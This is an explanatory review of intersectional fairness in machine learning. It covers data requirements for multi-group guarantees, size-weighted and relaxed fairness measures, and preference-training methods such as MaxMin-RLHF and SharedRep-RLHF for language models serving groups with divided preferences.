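*A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* (Sun, Chzhen and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower bound showing that the logarithmic growth in the data needed as the number of groups increases cannot be improved in general. The factor 1/α would remain even with only one group of interest, since finding one member takes 1/α random draws on average.

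Intersectional groups also need relatively little data. For very large families of groups that a program can't list person by person, the data requirement of Okoroafor's general algorithm has a factor of 1/α² instead of 1/α. With α = 1/1,024, that multiplies the amount of data needed by about another thousand.

Some guarantees don't require choosing α because their tolerance depends on group size. Sun and colleagues give each group a limit that shrinks as the square root of its expected number of members in the sample grows. With 10,000 people and a logarithmic term of 22, the limit would be about 7 points for women and 66 points for a subgroup of 50. Both limits are valid, but a 66-point limit is almost useless.

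Training a separate model for each of the smallest subgroups is simpler, but Sun and colleagues prove that it performs poorly when there are many groups. With 1,024 subgroups, each model would learn from about ten people. Predictions for women would come from 512 of these models, even though the data contain 5,000 women. Multi-group learning can also use a model trained on all 5,000.

Deng and Hsu found this advantage in practice on 12 US Census data sets for predicting income, health coverage and employment. They arranged the groups as a tree, for example by race, then sex, then age, and refined the predictions from the top down. On new data, their method was consistently more accurate than both a single model for everyone and separate models for each group. But each tree used only three attributes, so they didn't test the method with ten.

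Less data is needed when outcomes are predictable. *Group-realizable multi-group learning by minimizing empirical risk* (Ardeshir, Deng and colleagues, 2026) shows that if every group has a benchmark model that makes no errors, the number of people required scales with 1/ε instead of 1/ε². With ε = 0.05, this divides the totals in the table by 20, so ten evenly split attributes would require about 550,000 people. Error-free models are unrealistic for income or reoffending, but Sun and colleagues obtain a similar reduction under weaker conditions, such as when the best possible classifier for a group is among the benchmarks and nobody's outcome in that group is close to a 50/50 chance. In both cases, the number required still includes the factor 1/α.

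### Choosing whom to sample

Random sampling requires many people because most of those it finds belong to groups that already have plenty of data. In multi-distribution learning, the program chooses how many examples to take from each of several populations. With three 10% minorities, taking 8,800 people from each of the eight subgroups would require about 71,000 people, rather than the 8.8 million needed with random sampling. If each split were even, this method would not reduce the total, because a random sample would already contain the subgroups in equal numbers.

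A subgroup may not have enough members to recruit, however. If five minorities each make up 10% of the population and membership in each is independent of the others, one person in 100,000 belongs to all five. A country of 340 million would have about 3,400 such people, fewer than the 9,400 in the table. With ten such minorities, the expected number of people on Earth who belong to all ten is less than one.

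Abernethy, Awasthi and colleagues (2020), in *Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness*, choose whom to sample as training proceeds. They keep a fixed comparison set with members of every group. In each round, the program measures each group's loss on this set, draws a new person from the group with the highest loss, and adjusts the model slightly to reduce the loss on that person. The output is the average of the models from all the rounds. When the loss is convex, as in logistic regression, the expected worst-group loss after T rounds is at most

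v + W × L/√T + 2R

where v is the lowest achievable worst-group loss. W is the greatest distance the model's parameters can move from their starting point, and L is how steeply a group's loss can change. R is the largest difference, for any model and any group, between loss on the comparison set and true loss.

The middle term does not grow with the number of groups, so active sampling makes good use of each new person's data. But R depends on the smallest group in the comparison set, as it does in Diana and colleagues' bound. If a badly served subgroup has only ten people in that set, its measured loss may be low by chance, so the program may sample from another subgroup instead.

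Abernethy and colleagues also analyze a version that draws from existing data instead of recruiting new people. Their guarantee for that version covers only the training loss, so it does not limit the gap between the loss on the training data and the loss on new people.

Active sampling can also draw nearly all its samples from a group whose outcomes are hard to predict. Abernethy and colleagues suggest mixing data from the whole population into each group's data. This spreads the sampling more widely but gives less priority to the worst-off group.

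Another approach is to divide a fixed budget among the groups in advance. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, study a linear model for two groups. Their objective is a weighted average of the groups' errors, not the max-min objective. If the designer already knows how features are distributed in each group, the best plan collects more outcomes from groups with more weight in the objective and more variable features. If the designer doesn't know these distributions and the groups' outcomes depend on features in very different ways, the best plan moves toward equal samples, even when one group has more weight.

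Collecting more outcomes can be costly. A lender sees the characteristics of all its applicants but learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. It would have to make thousands of loans that it would reject under its current model to get 8,800 outcomes from a rarely approved subgroup.

### Weighting unfairness by group size

A fairness definition needs less data if it is looser for small groups. Okoroafor's main theorem guarantees that each group's excess loss, multiplied by the group's share of the population, stays below ε. With ε = 0.05, any group smaller than 5% of the population satisfies this condition however badly the model performs on it, because its weighted loss can't exceed its share. Protecting such small groups requires the version with α, which needs more data.

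Several definitions that need less data can leave out a small subgroup even when the model treats it very differently. Suppose a bank's model approves 50% of all applicants but only 10% of a subgroup that makes up 0.5% of them. Among 10,000 applicants, the subgroup has 50 members, and the model approves 5 of them instead of the 25 it would approve at the overall rate. With three attributes and the values used above, the full multi-group guarantee would need data on about 1.8 million people to protect a subgroup this small.

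Kearns and colleagues, who described fairness gerrymandering, multiply a subgroup's share of the population by the difference between its rate of favorable predictions and the overall rate. The model is fair if this number stays within a tolerance for every subgroup. In the example, it is

0.005 × |0.50 − 0.10| = 0.002

The weighting makes the number easy to estimate. With 50 people, the measured approval rate has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Multiplying by 0.005 reduces this error to about 0.0002, but it also reduces a 40-point disadvantage to 0.002.

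With a tolerance of 0.005, the model passes. It would pass even if it rejected every member of the subgroup, because the test multiplies the gap by the subgroup's share of applicants, which is less than 0.005. A 40-point gap would count as a violation only if the subgroup made up more than 1.25% of applicants.

Maximum subgroup discrepancy compares a subgroup's share of the approved applicants with its share of the rejected ones, and reports the largest difference for any subgroup. In the example, the subgroup makes up 0.1% of approved applicants and 0.9% of rejected ones, a difference of 0.008. Němeček and colleagues prove that the two measures are closely related:

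discrepancy = weighted gap/(approval rate × rejection rate)

Here, 0.002/(0.5 × 0.5) gives the same 0.008. The denominator is the same for every subgroup, so for any model the same subgroup is the most unfairly treated under both measures. The amount of data needed to estimate the discrepancy grows in proportion to the number of attributes, whereas the amount needed to estimate total variation, a standard distance between two populations that counts every difference in their make-up, grows exponentially.

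These measures don't always pick out the worst-off subgroup. A group that makes up 30% of applicants and has an approval rate 2 points below average gets a weighted gap of 0.006, three times that of the subgroup with the 40-point gap. With a tolerance of 0.005, a training program would sacrifice accuracy to narrow the 2-point gap and leave the 40-point gap alone. The measures also ignore the direction of a gap, so they can pick out a group that the model favors. Because they measure parity, a model that rejects everyone gets a perfect score.

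### Training with millions of subgroups

Němeček and colleagues use the size-weighted measure to train models with mixed-integer optimisation, which solves problems where some quantities must be whole numbers. Their program finds an accurate classifier, then searches for a subgroup whose weighted gap exceeds the tolerance. If it finds one, it adds a constraint for that subgroup and solves the problem again. This avoids having to write down a constraint for every subgroup.

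They tested it on five sets of Census data from California, limiting differences in false positive rates. The tolerance was 0.01, except in one data set where they used 0.005 because an ordinary model already met 0.01. One data set had 12 protected attributes and about 56 million groups, counting partial combinations, but no run needed more than 47 constraints. On the training data, the models met the tolerance almost exactly. On new data, the models slightly exceeded it, mostly by less than half of the tolerance, but their violations were still notably smaller than those of an ordinary model. Accuracy fell modestly.

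The earlier algorithm by Kearns and colleagues searches for unfairly treated groups with a linear model. The exact search, which uses mixed-integer optimisation, consistently found larger violations among the same kinds of groups. An auditor who used the earlier algorithm could therefore certify a model whose violations exceed the tolerance.

Over 99% of the 56 million groups automatically satisfy the guarantee at a tolerance of 0.01, because they have too few members in the training data to violate it. The program trained on 10,000 people at a time. With 12 attributes, each person belongs to 4,096 groups, which makes about 41 million memberships, or less than one per group on average. A group can violate the tolerance only if it includes at least 100 people in the training data for whom a favorable prediction would be wrong. At most 0.7% of the groups can have 100 members of any kind.

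### Leaving a small share of people unprotected

Molina and Loiseau object that weighting subgroups by size permits very unfair treatment of tiny ones. They prefer the strict measure, the largest ratio between any two subgroups' chances of the same prediction, but they also propose a relaxed version. It draws a random prediction, then two random people who received it, and compares the probabilities of that prediction in their subgroups. A model is (ε, δ)-probably fair if the logarithm of the ratio of these two probabilities exceeds ε in at most a share δ of such pairs.

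By the strict measure, the bank's model is unfair because it approves other applicants five times as often as members of the subgroup. If the model treats all other applicants alike, this disparity appears only in pairs with exactly one member of the subgroup, which make up about 1% of all pairs. Setting δ to 1% therefore leaves the subgroup out entirely.

The relaxed measure catches a problem that size weighting can miss. Suppose 20 subgroups, each 0.5% of applicants, have an approval rate of 10%, while the overall rate is 50%. Each subgroup has a weighted gap of 0.002 and passes, so size weighting misses the problem unless several of them form a larger protected group that fails. Yet the model treats a tenth of applicants badly. About 17% of random pairs would show the difference, so the model would fail the relaxed measure with any δ below that.

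Molina and Loiseau give several reasons for accepting some exemptions. When there are very many subgroups, protecting each of them could greatly reduce accuracy while affecting hardly anyone. A company might instead compensate those few people directly. It may also have little reason to guarantee fairness for groups it almost never deals with, as long as it updates the guarantee when its clientele changes.

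The exemption also lets them draw conclusions about subgroups from marginal groups, which have much more data. If the attributes are independent, both in the population and among people with the same prediction, the unfairness between subgroups is at most the sum of the unfairness on each attribute. For instance, if approval and rejection rates differ by a factor of at most 1.2 between sexes and 1.3 between races, they differ by a factor of at most 1.56 between any two subgroups. In the fairness gerrymandering example, race and gender are independent in the population but not among those who pass, so this bound does not apply.

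Molina and Loiseau acknowledge that real attributes almost never meet these conditions. Their general bound adds a term for dependence between attributes. This term is proportional to 1/√δ, where δ is the exempt share, so reducing that share from 10% to 0.1% makes the term ten times as large.

### A minimum size for protected subgroups

The third way to reduce the amount of data needed is to leave out the smallest subgroups. *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (2025) introduces subgroup-subset fairness, which compares the predictions for each group on a chosen list with the predictions for everyone else. The list contains every marginal group, every combination of two attributes, and any full subgroup above a minimum share of the data. The paper proves that the error in measuring unfairness depends mainly on the number of people in the smallest group on the list, and only logarithmically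 on the length of the list.

With a cut-off of 1%, the bank's subgroup is too small to be listed separately. Its members still count in larger groups, but this gives them little protection. In a marginal group that contains half of all applicants, for example, the subgroup's 40-point gap lowers the group's approval rate by only 0.4 points.

In a data set of 1,994 US communities, combining all 18 binary attributes gives 262,144 possible subgroups, but only 1,180 contain at least one community. Of these, 1,175 each make up no more than 1% of the data, so a 1% size cut-off leaves only five.

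Even groups above the cut-off may be too small for a guarantee. One percent of the 1,994 communities is about 20, and for a group of that size the theorem's error term is larger than the largest possible gap, so the theorem gives no useful bound. In the Adult income data, the same 1% cut-off would exclude a subgroup of 400 people. The theorem depends on the number of members in a group, so it does not justify using the same percentage for data sets of very different sizes.

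In experiments with very sparse subgroups, the new method controlled unfairness between marginal groups better than the algorithm of Kearns and colleagues. But the main measure of subgroup fairness again multiplied each gap by the subgroup's share, so tiny subgroups hardly affected it. In a separate analysis by subgroup size, large subgroups remained consistently fair, but lowering the cut-off did not ensure fairness for small ones.

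### Excluding the people the analysis was meant to find

Němeček and colleagues acknowledge the main criticism of such definitions, which is that they neglect subgroups with little data and are therefore an inadequate remedy for intersectional bias. They cite a 2022 philosophical analysis by Youjin Kong.

The criticism is strong because the exemptions tend to fall on people who belong to several minorities. If three independent minorities each make up 10% of the population, 72.9% of people belong to none of them, 8.1% belong only to any given one, 0.9% belong only to any given two, and 0.1% belong to all three. A 1% cut-off on full subgroups would therefore keep everyone who belongs to at most one minority and leave out everyone who belongs to two or more. Crenshaw's idea of intersectionality was meant to reveal how these people are treated. Subgroup-subset fairness reduces this effect by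 protecting pairs of attributes. It would cover Black women as a group, but could still miss Black women over 60.

Defenders reply that a method can't certify how a model treats people who are missing from the data. According to *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness*, there is "no hope" of guaranteeing fairness for every subgroup with limited data. Němeček and colleagues argue that all subgroups with enough data are still worth evaluating.

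This reply justifies leaving a subgroup uncertified when it has too few members, but not ignoring evidence already in the sample. If the bank's true approval rate for the subgroup were 50%, the chance of seeing 5 or fewer approvals among 50 people would be about two in a billion. Such a result would be convincing evidence of unequal treatment even if the auditor had tested a million subgroups. Yet the weighted gap of 0.002 would still pass, and it would pass even with a million applicants, 5,000 of them in the subgroup, because the subgroup's share would be the same.

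A rule based on the number of members would treat the two situations differently. With 50 people, an auditor can detect a 40-point gap but can't reliably detect a 10-point one, because a model with no gap would approve 20 or fewer of the 50 about 10% of the time. The auditor could report the 40-point gap as a violation and list a subgroup with an apparent 10-point gap as having too little data for a conclusion. Under the size-weighted measure with a tolerance of 0.005, the model would pass in both cases.

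## Language models trained on divided preferences

In the cases so far, every group wanted correct predictions from a model. But people who use a language model can disagree about what a good answer is. If one group wants short answers and another wants long ones, a model that treats everyone alike can't fully satisfy both, however capable it is.

### From comparisons to a reward

Developers commonly train a language model on people's preferences in three steps, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF):

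1. Fine-tune the model on examples of good answers. The result is the starting model.
2. Show annotators pairs of answers to the same prompt and ask which they prefer. Use their choices to fit a reward model, a second network that gives each answer a score.
3. Adjust the language model so that its answers get higher scores, with a penalty for drifting away from the starting model.

The second step usually assumes that the chance of an annotator preferring answer y₁ to answer y₂ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

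P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r(y₁) − r(y₂))))

The third step maximises the average reward minus β × KL, where KL measures how far the model's answers have moved from the starting model's, and β sets the size of the penalty.

Suppose 80% of the comparisons come from a group that prefers answer A to answer B nine times in ten, and 20% come from a group with the opposite preference. In the pooled data, A wins 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74% of the time. A reward model that fits this data gives A a lead of ln(0.74/0.26), or about 1.05. The majority's own lead is 2.2, so the reward model is a kind of compromise. The language model does not preserve this compromise, because the best solution to the third step multiplies the starting odds of A by e^(1.05/β). With β = 0.1, a model that began with A and B equally likely would choose A about 35,000 times as often as B.

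In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) prove that this shortfall is unavoidable with a single reward model. Their lower bound on a group's loss rises as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the data falls. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) found that existing reward models consistently favor the opinions of some demographic groups over those of others.

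### A reward model for each group

MaxMin-RLHF fits a separate reward model r_u for each group u and trains one language model, π, on the max-min objective:

max_π min_u (average of r_u) − β × KL

At each step, the program estimates every group's average reward, picks the group with the lowest, and updates the language model to raise that group's reward.

If nobody has labelled the groups, the program can form them from the annotators' choices. It starts with one reward model per group, with the number of groups set by the developer, and assigns each annotator to the model that best predicts their choices. It then refits each model on its own annotators and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. The groups are based on taste, so the members of a subgroup such as Black women over 60 could be scattered across several of them.

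Rewards are also hard to compare across groups. Preference comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so adding 5 to every score in one group's reward model would leave its predictions unchanged. But that group would appear to be served 5 points better, and the program might prioritize another group. Developers therefore have to put the rewards on a common scale, and their choice of scale can determine which group counts as worst off.

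Chakraborty and colleagues first tested MaxMin-RLHF on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, using the task of continuing film reviews. They simulated a majority group, with 80% of the data, that preferred positive text and a minority group that preferred short text. Training with a single reward model produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short.

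A larger test used Tulu2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and GPT-4 simulated the annotators. The table shows results for one of three pairs of simulated groups. A group's win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4, judging by that group's preferences, chose the trained model's answer over the original model's.

| Majority to minority | Reward model's accuracy, majority | Reward model's accuracy, minority | Win rate, majority | Win rate, minority |
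|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 54.8% | 48.0% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | | | 57.5% | 60.0% |

When the majority was only twice the size of the minority, the single reward model predicted the minority's choices slightly less accurately than a coin toss would. The minority's win rate was below 50% in each of the unequal mixtures, so preference training seems to have made the language model worse for the minority than it was before.

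The improvement from MaxMin-RLHF is less certain. Its reward models apparently came from evenly split groups of 30 simulated users each, so the fairest comparison is with the 1:1 row. Compared with that row, MaxMin-RLHF raised the lower of the two win rates by 5.5 points for this pair and by 0.8 and 2.9 points for the other two. All the tests used the same 50 prompts, and a win rate from 50 independent judgements has a standard error of about 7 points.

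Because the split was even, this test also did not show how MaxMin-RLHF performs when one group is small. The computation required is another obstacle to using it with many subgroups. *MPO* (2025) describes the method as unstable to train and computationally demanding because it needs several reward models, and ten binary attributes would require 1,024 of them.

### When the minority is small

Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the film-review test while varying the minority's share of the data. As that share fell, the minority's score under MaxMin-RLHF dropped well below the score of a model trained on the true rewards. The minority's results came close to the majority's only once its share reached about 20%.

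That figure comes from one task with two simulated groups, so it is not a general threshold. It is still hard for intersecting groups to meet, because two evenly split attributes give subgroups of 25% and three give 12.5%.

Each group's reward model learns only from that group's comparisons. For rewards that are a weighted sum of known features, the standard error bound is proportional to 1/√N_u, where N_u is the number of comparisons from group u, much like Diana and colleagues' bound for classifiers. A group with 1% of the data has a bound ten times as large as one based on all the data. For a group defined by ten evenly split attributes, the bound would be 32 times as large.

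Training the language model then magnifies the error. Suppose 1,000 possible answers are equally good for a group, but their estimated rewards contain independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation s. The program favors the answer with the highest estimate, which on average overstates that answer's reward by 3.2 × s. The error is largest for small groups, because their s is largest. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, identifies this amplification as one of the field's main open problems. An overestimate can also make a badly served group look well served, so that the program stops giving it priority.

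MaxMin-RLHF can also leave the majority worse off. In a second film-review test, with a minority of 1%, the majority scored 0.445 under MaxMin-RLHF and 0.693 under the alternative that Mukherjee and colleagues propose. Their method also gave the minority a higher score, so serving the minority well did not require the majority's lower score under MaxMin-RLHF.

### Sharing what groups have in common

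Mukherjee and colleagues' remedy, SharedRep-RLHF, assumes that all groups care about a few common traits but weigh them differently. It writes the parameters of group u's reward model as

θ_u = B × w_u

Each of the K columns of B describes one trait, and w_u holds the group's weights, which are never negative and add up to 1. In the second film-review test, the traits were positive sentiment and conciseness. The majority's true weights were 0 and 1, respectively, and the minority's were 0.7 and 0.3. The program learns the traits from everyone's comparisons and then applies the max-min objective as before. This requires knowing which group each annotator belongs to.

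Mukherjee and colleagues state an error limit that uses the size of the whole data set instead of N_u. This can't be right in general, because a group that supplied no comparisons would get the same guarantee as the others, even though the program would have no data for learning that group's weights. The proof mistakenly treats each group's error as constrained by everyone's comparisons, when only the group's own comparisons constrain it.

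The real saving is smaller but still useful. With two traits whose weights add up to 1, a group's own data have to determine only one number, compared with 768 for a separate linear reward model built on GPT-2's features.

The next table gives the minority's average score in two tasks. The second used school mathematics problems and a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The majority wanted brief solutions, the minority wanted detailed, question-led explanations, and both groups gave some weight to correct answers.

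| Minority's share | Film reviews, MaxMin | Film reviews, SharedRep | Mathematics, MaxMin | Mathematics, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |
| Trained on true rewards | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.415 | 0.415 |

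The largest gain was on the mathematics problems with a 5% minority. By the minority's standards, MaxMin-RLHF's answers beat those of the model trained on true rewards 4.9% of the time, and SharedRep-RLHF's did so 25.3% of the time. Mukherjee and colleagues report this as a gain of "up to 20%". On the film reviews, the win rate rose by 0.8 to 7.5 points.

Separate reward models did better on the mathematics problems when the minority share was 15% or 20%. The assumption of shared traits can do more harm than good once a group has enough data of its own.

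Both tasks also suit the method, because Mukherjee and colleagues built a shared trait into each. The original film-review test had no common trait to learn, since one group wanted only positive text and the other only short text. As in audits that pool scores across related subgroups, a small group that differs from the rest may get an estimate too close to theirs.

Some methods for individual users have similar designs. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), each person provides too little data to train a separate reward model, so methods describe each person by a few numbers in a shared space. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) instead discards comparisons on which a minority agrees with a general reward model. This focuses training on what is distinctive about the minority, but further reduces the already scarce data.

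### Following the lowest score

Two studies by one team compared ways of combining groups' rewards when each group keeps its data private, an arrangement called federated learning. A central server sends the language model's answers to every group. Each group scores them with its own preference predictor, and the server combines the scores into one reward.

Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, trained Google's small model Gemma-2-2B to predict how people in different countries answer survey questions, treating each country as one group. They compared four ways to combine the groups' scores: taking the lowest, taking the highest, averaging them, and using an adaptive scheme that gives more weight to groups that scored low in the past.

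The differences for the worst-served country were tiny. When the model ranked the possible answers and trained on the Borda score, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives more credit for getting the top places right, that country scored 0.45 with adaptive weighting, 0.44 with the lowest score and 0.47 with the plain average. (The paper's discussion gives 0.61 for adaptive weighting, but in its table that is the average across countries.)

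The follow-up, *APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026), found larger differences. It used three models and added a survey of US demographic groups. In the revised adaptive scheme, each group's weight is proportional to e^((1 − h)/0.1), where h is a running average of the group's past scores, so a group whose average is 0.1 lower than another's gets 2.7 times the weight. The table shows the worst-served group's Borda score on held-out questions.

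| Groups and model | Before preference training | Average | Lowest score | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries, Gemma-2-2B | 0.329 | 0.359 | 0.420 | 0.461 |
| Countries, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.450 | 0.417 | 0.431 | 0.487 |
| Countries, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.351 | 0.353 | 0.409 | 0.429 |
| US groups, Gemma-2-2B | 0.318 | 0.309 | 0.312 | 0.315 |
| US groups, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.253 | 0.270 | 0.294 | 0.285 |
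| US groups, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.239 | 0.210 | 0.237 | 0.230 |

For countries, adaptive weighting served the worst-off group better than following the lowest score did, including when the models predicted the share of people choosing each answer. In that task, the worst-country scores were 0.843, 0.834 and 0.809 with adaptive weighting, and 0.808, 0.801 and 0.786 when following the lowest score. In the US results, following the lowest score did slightly better in the ranking task for two of the three models, and for Gemma and Qwen no method raised the worst-off group above its level before preference training.

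The server was designed to raise the lowest score, yet it ended up with a lower minimum than a rival, partly because the evaluation calculated the minimum differently. The server took the lowest score separately for each question, whereas the evaluation averaged each group's scores over all the questions and then took the lowest average.

Suppose one model scores 0.9 for country A and 0.3 for country B on the first question, and the reverse on the second. Both countries average 0.6, but the lowest score on each question is 0.3. A second model that scores 0.4 for everyone on both questions ranks higher under the server's measure, although it leaves both countries worse off. MaxMin-RLHF avoids this problem because it compares groups by their average reward.

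Following a single group can also make training less steady, because each update ignores every other group's score and may undo the previous update. Adaptive weighting changes the groups' weights gradually, as the regulator did in Diana and colleagues' game. Its success is therefore better evidence about how to raise the lowest group's score than about whether that should be the goal.

Neither study tests how sparse data affect the result. The same fixed predictors supplied the rewards in training and the targets in evaluation, so the evaluation would not reveal any error in a small group's predictor.

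### Attributes and intersections

None of these four studies trains a model for subgroups that combine protected attributes. Chakraborty et al. and Mukherjee et al. define their groups by simulated tastes and use no protected attributes. The federated studies use one attribute at a time, either country or a US category such as sex, race, religion, income or region. The US survey has separate scores for white people and for people in the South, but no score for white women in the South.

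*Whose View of Safety?* (2025) measured preferences at intersections of groups without training models for them. It asked people to judge the safety of AI-generated images and calculated the ratio of agreement within each group to agreement with outsiders. For the six combinations of gender and generation, the ratio was between 0.98 and 1.06. Subgroups like these judge the images almost the same way as everyone else, so fitting a reward model to each would leave less data per model for little benefit. Combinations that include ethnicity may differ more.

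Having more annotators from a group may not be enough to make a model match that group's judgements. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) studied content moderation with intersectional groups and found that the models' judgements matched least well with those of the largest group, which had 169 annotators.

However, *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2026), a theoretical paper that is not about language models, still recommends collecting more data from minority groups. It derives an error limit that depends mainly on those groups' sample sizes.

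*Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to preference training. An AI model predicts most of the preference labels, and a limited budget pays for real ones. The method treats each simulated person, or persona, as a separate recipient and measures how accurately the labels represent that persona's preferences. A parameter, ρ, controls how much priority badly represented personas get. At ρ = 1, the method maximises average accuracy, and as ρ becomes very negative, it approaches the max-min solution.

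In one collection, the worst-represented tenth of personas scored 77.1% with no real labels. With real labels for 20% of comparisons, they scored 81.8% when the program chose the comparisons at random and 87.5% when it chose them with ρ = 1. Lowering ρ to −5 raised the score of the worst-represented tenth by only another 0.08 to 0.29 points across four collections. Nearly all the benefit came from finding labels that were likely to be wrong rather than from giving priority to the worst-off.

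The method relies on three other language models to find those labels, and they may share the first model's mistakes. Suppose the first model gives a 90% chance that someone prefers answer A when the true chance is 10%. The expected squared error is 0.73. If the other models also say 90%, the method estimates the error at 0.09 and will probably spend its budget on someone else.
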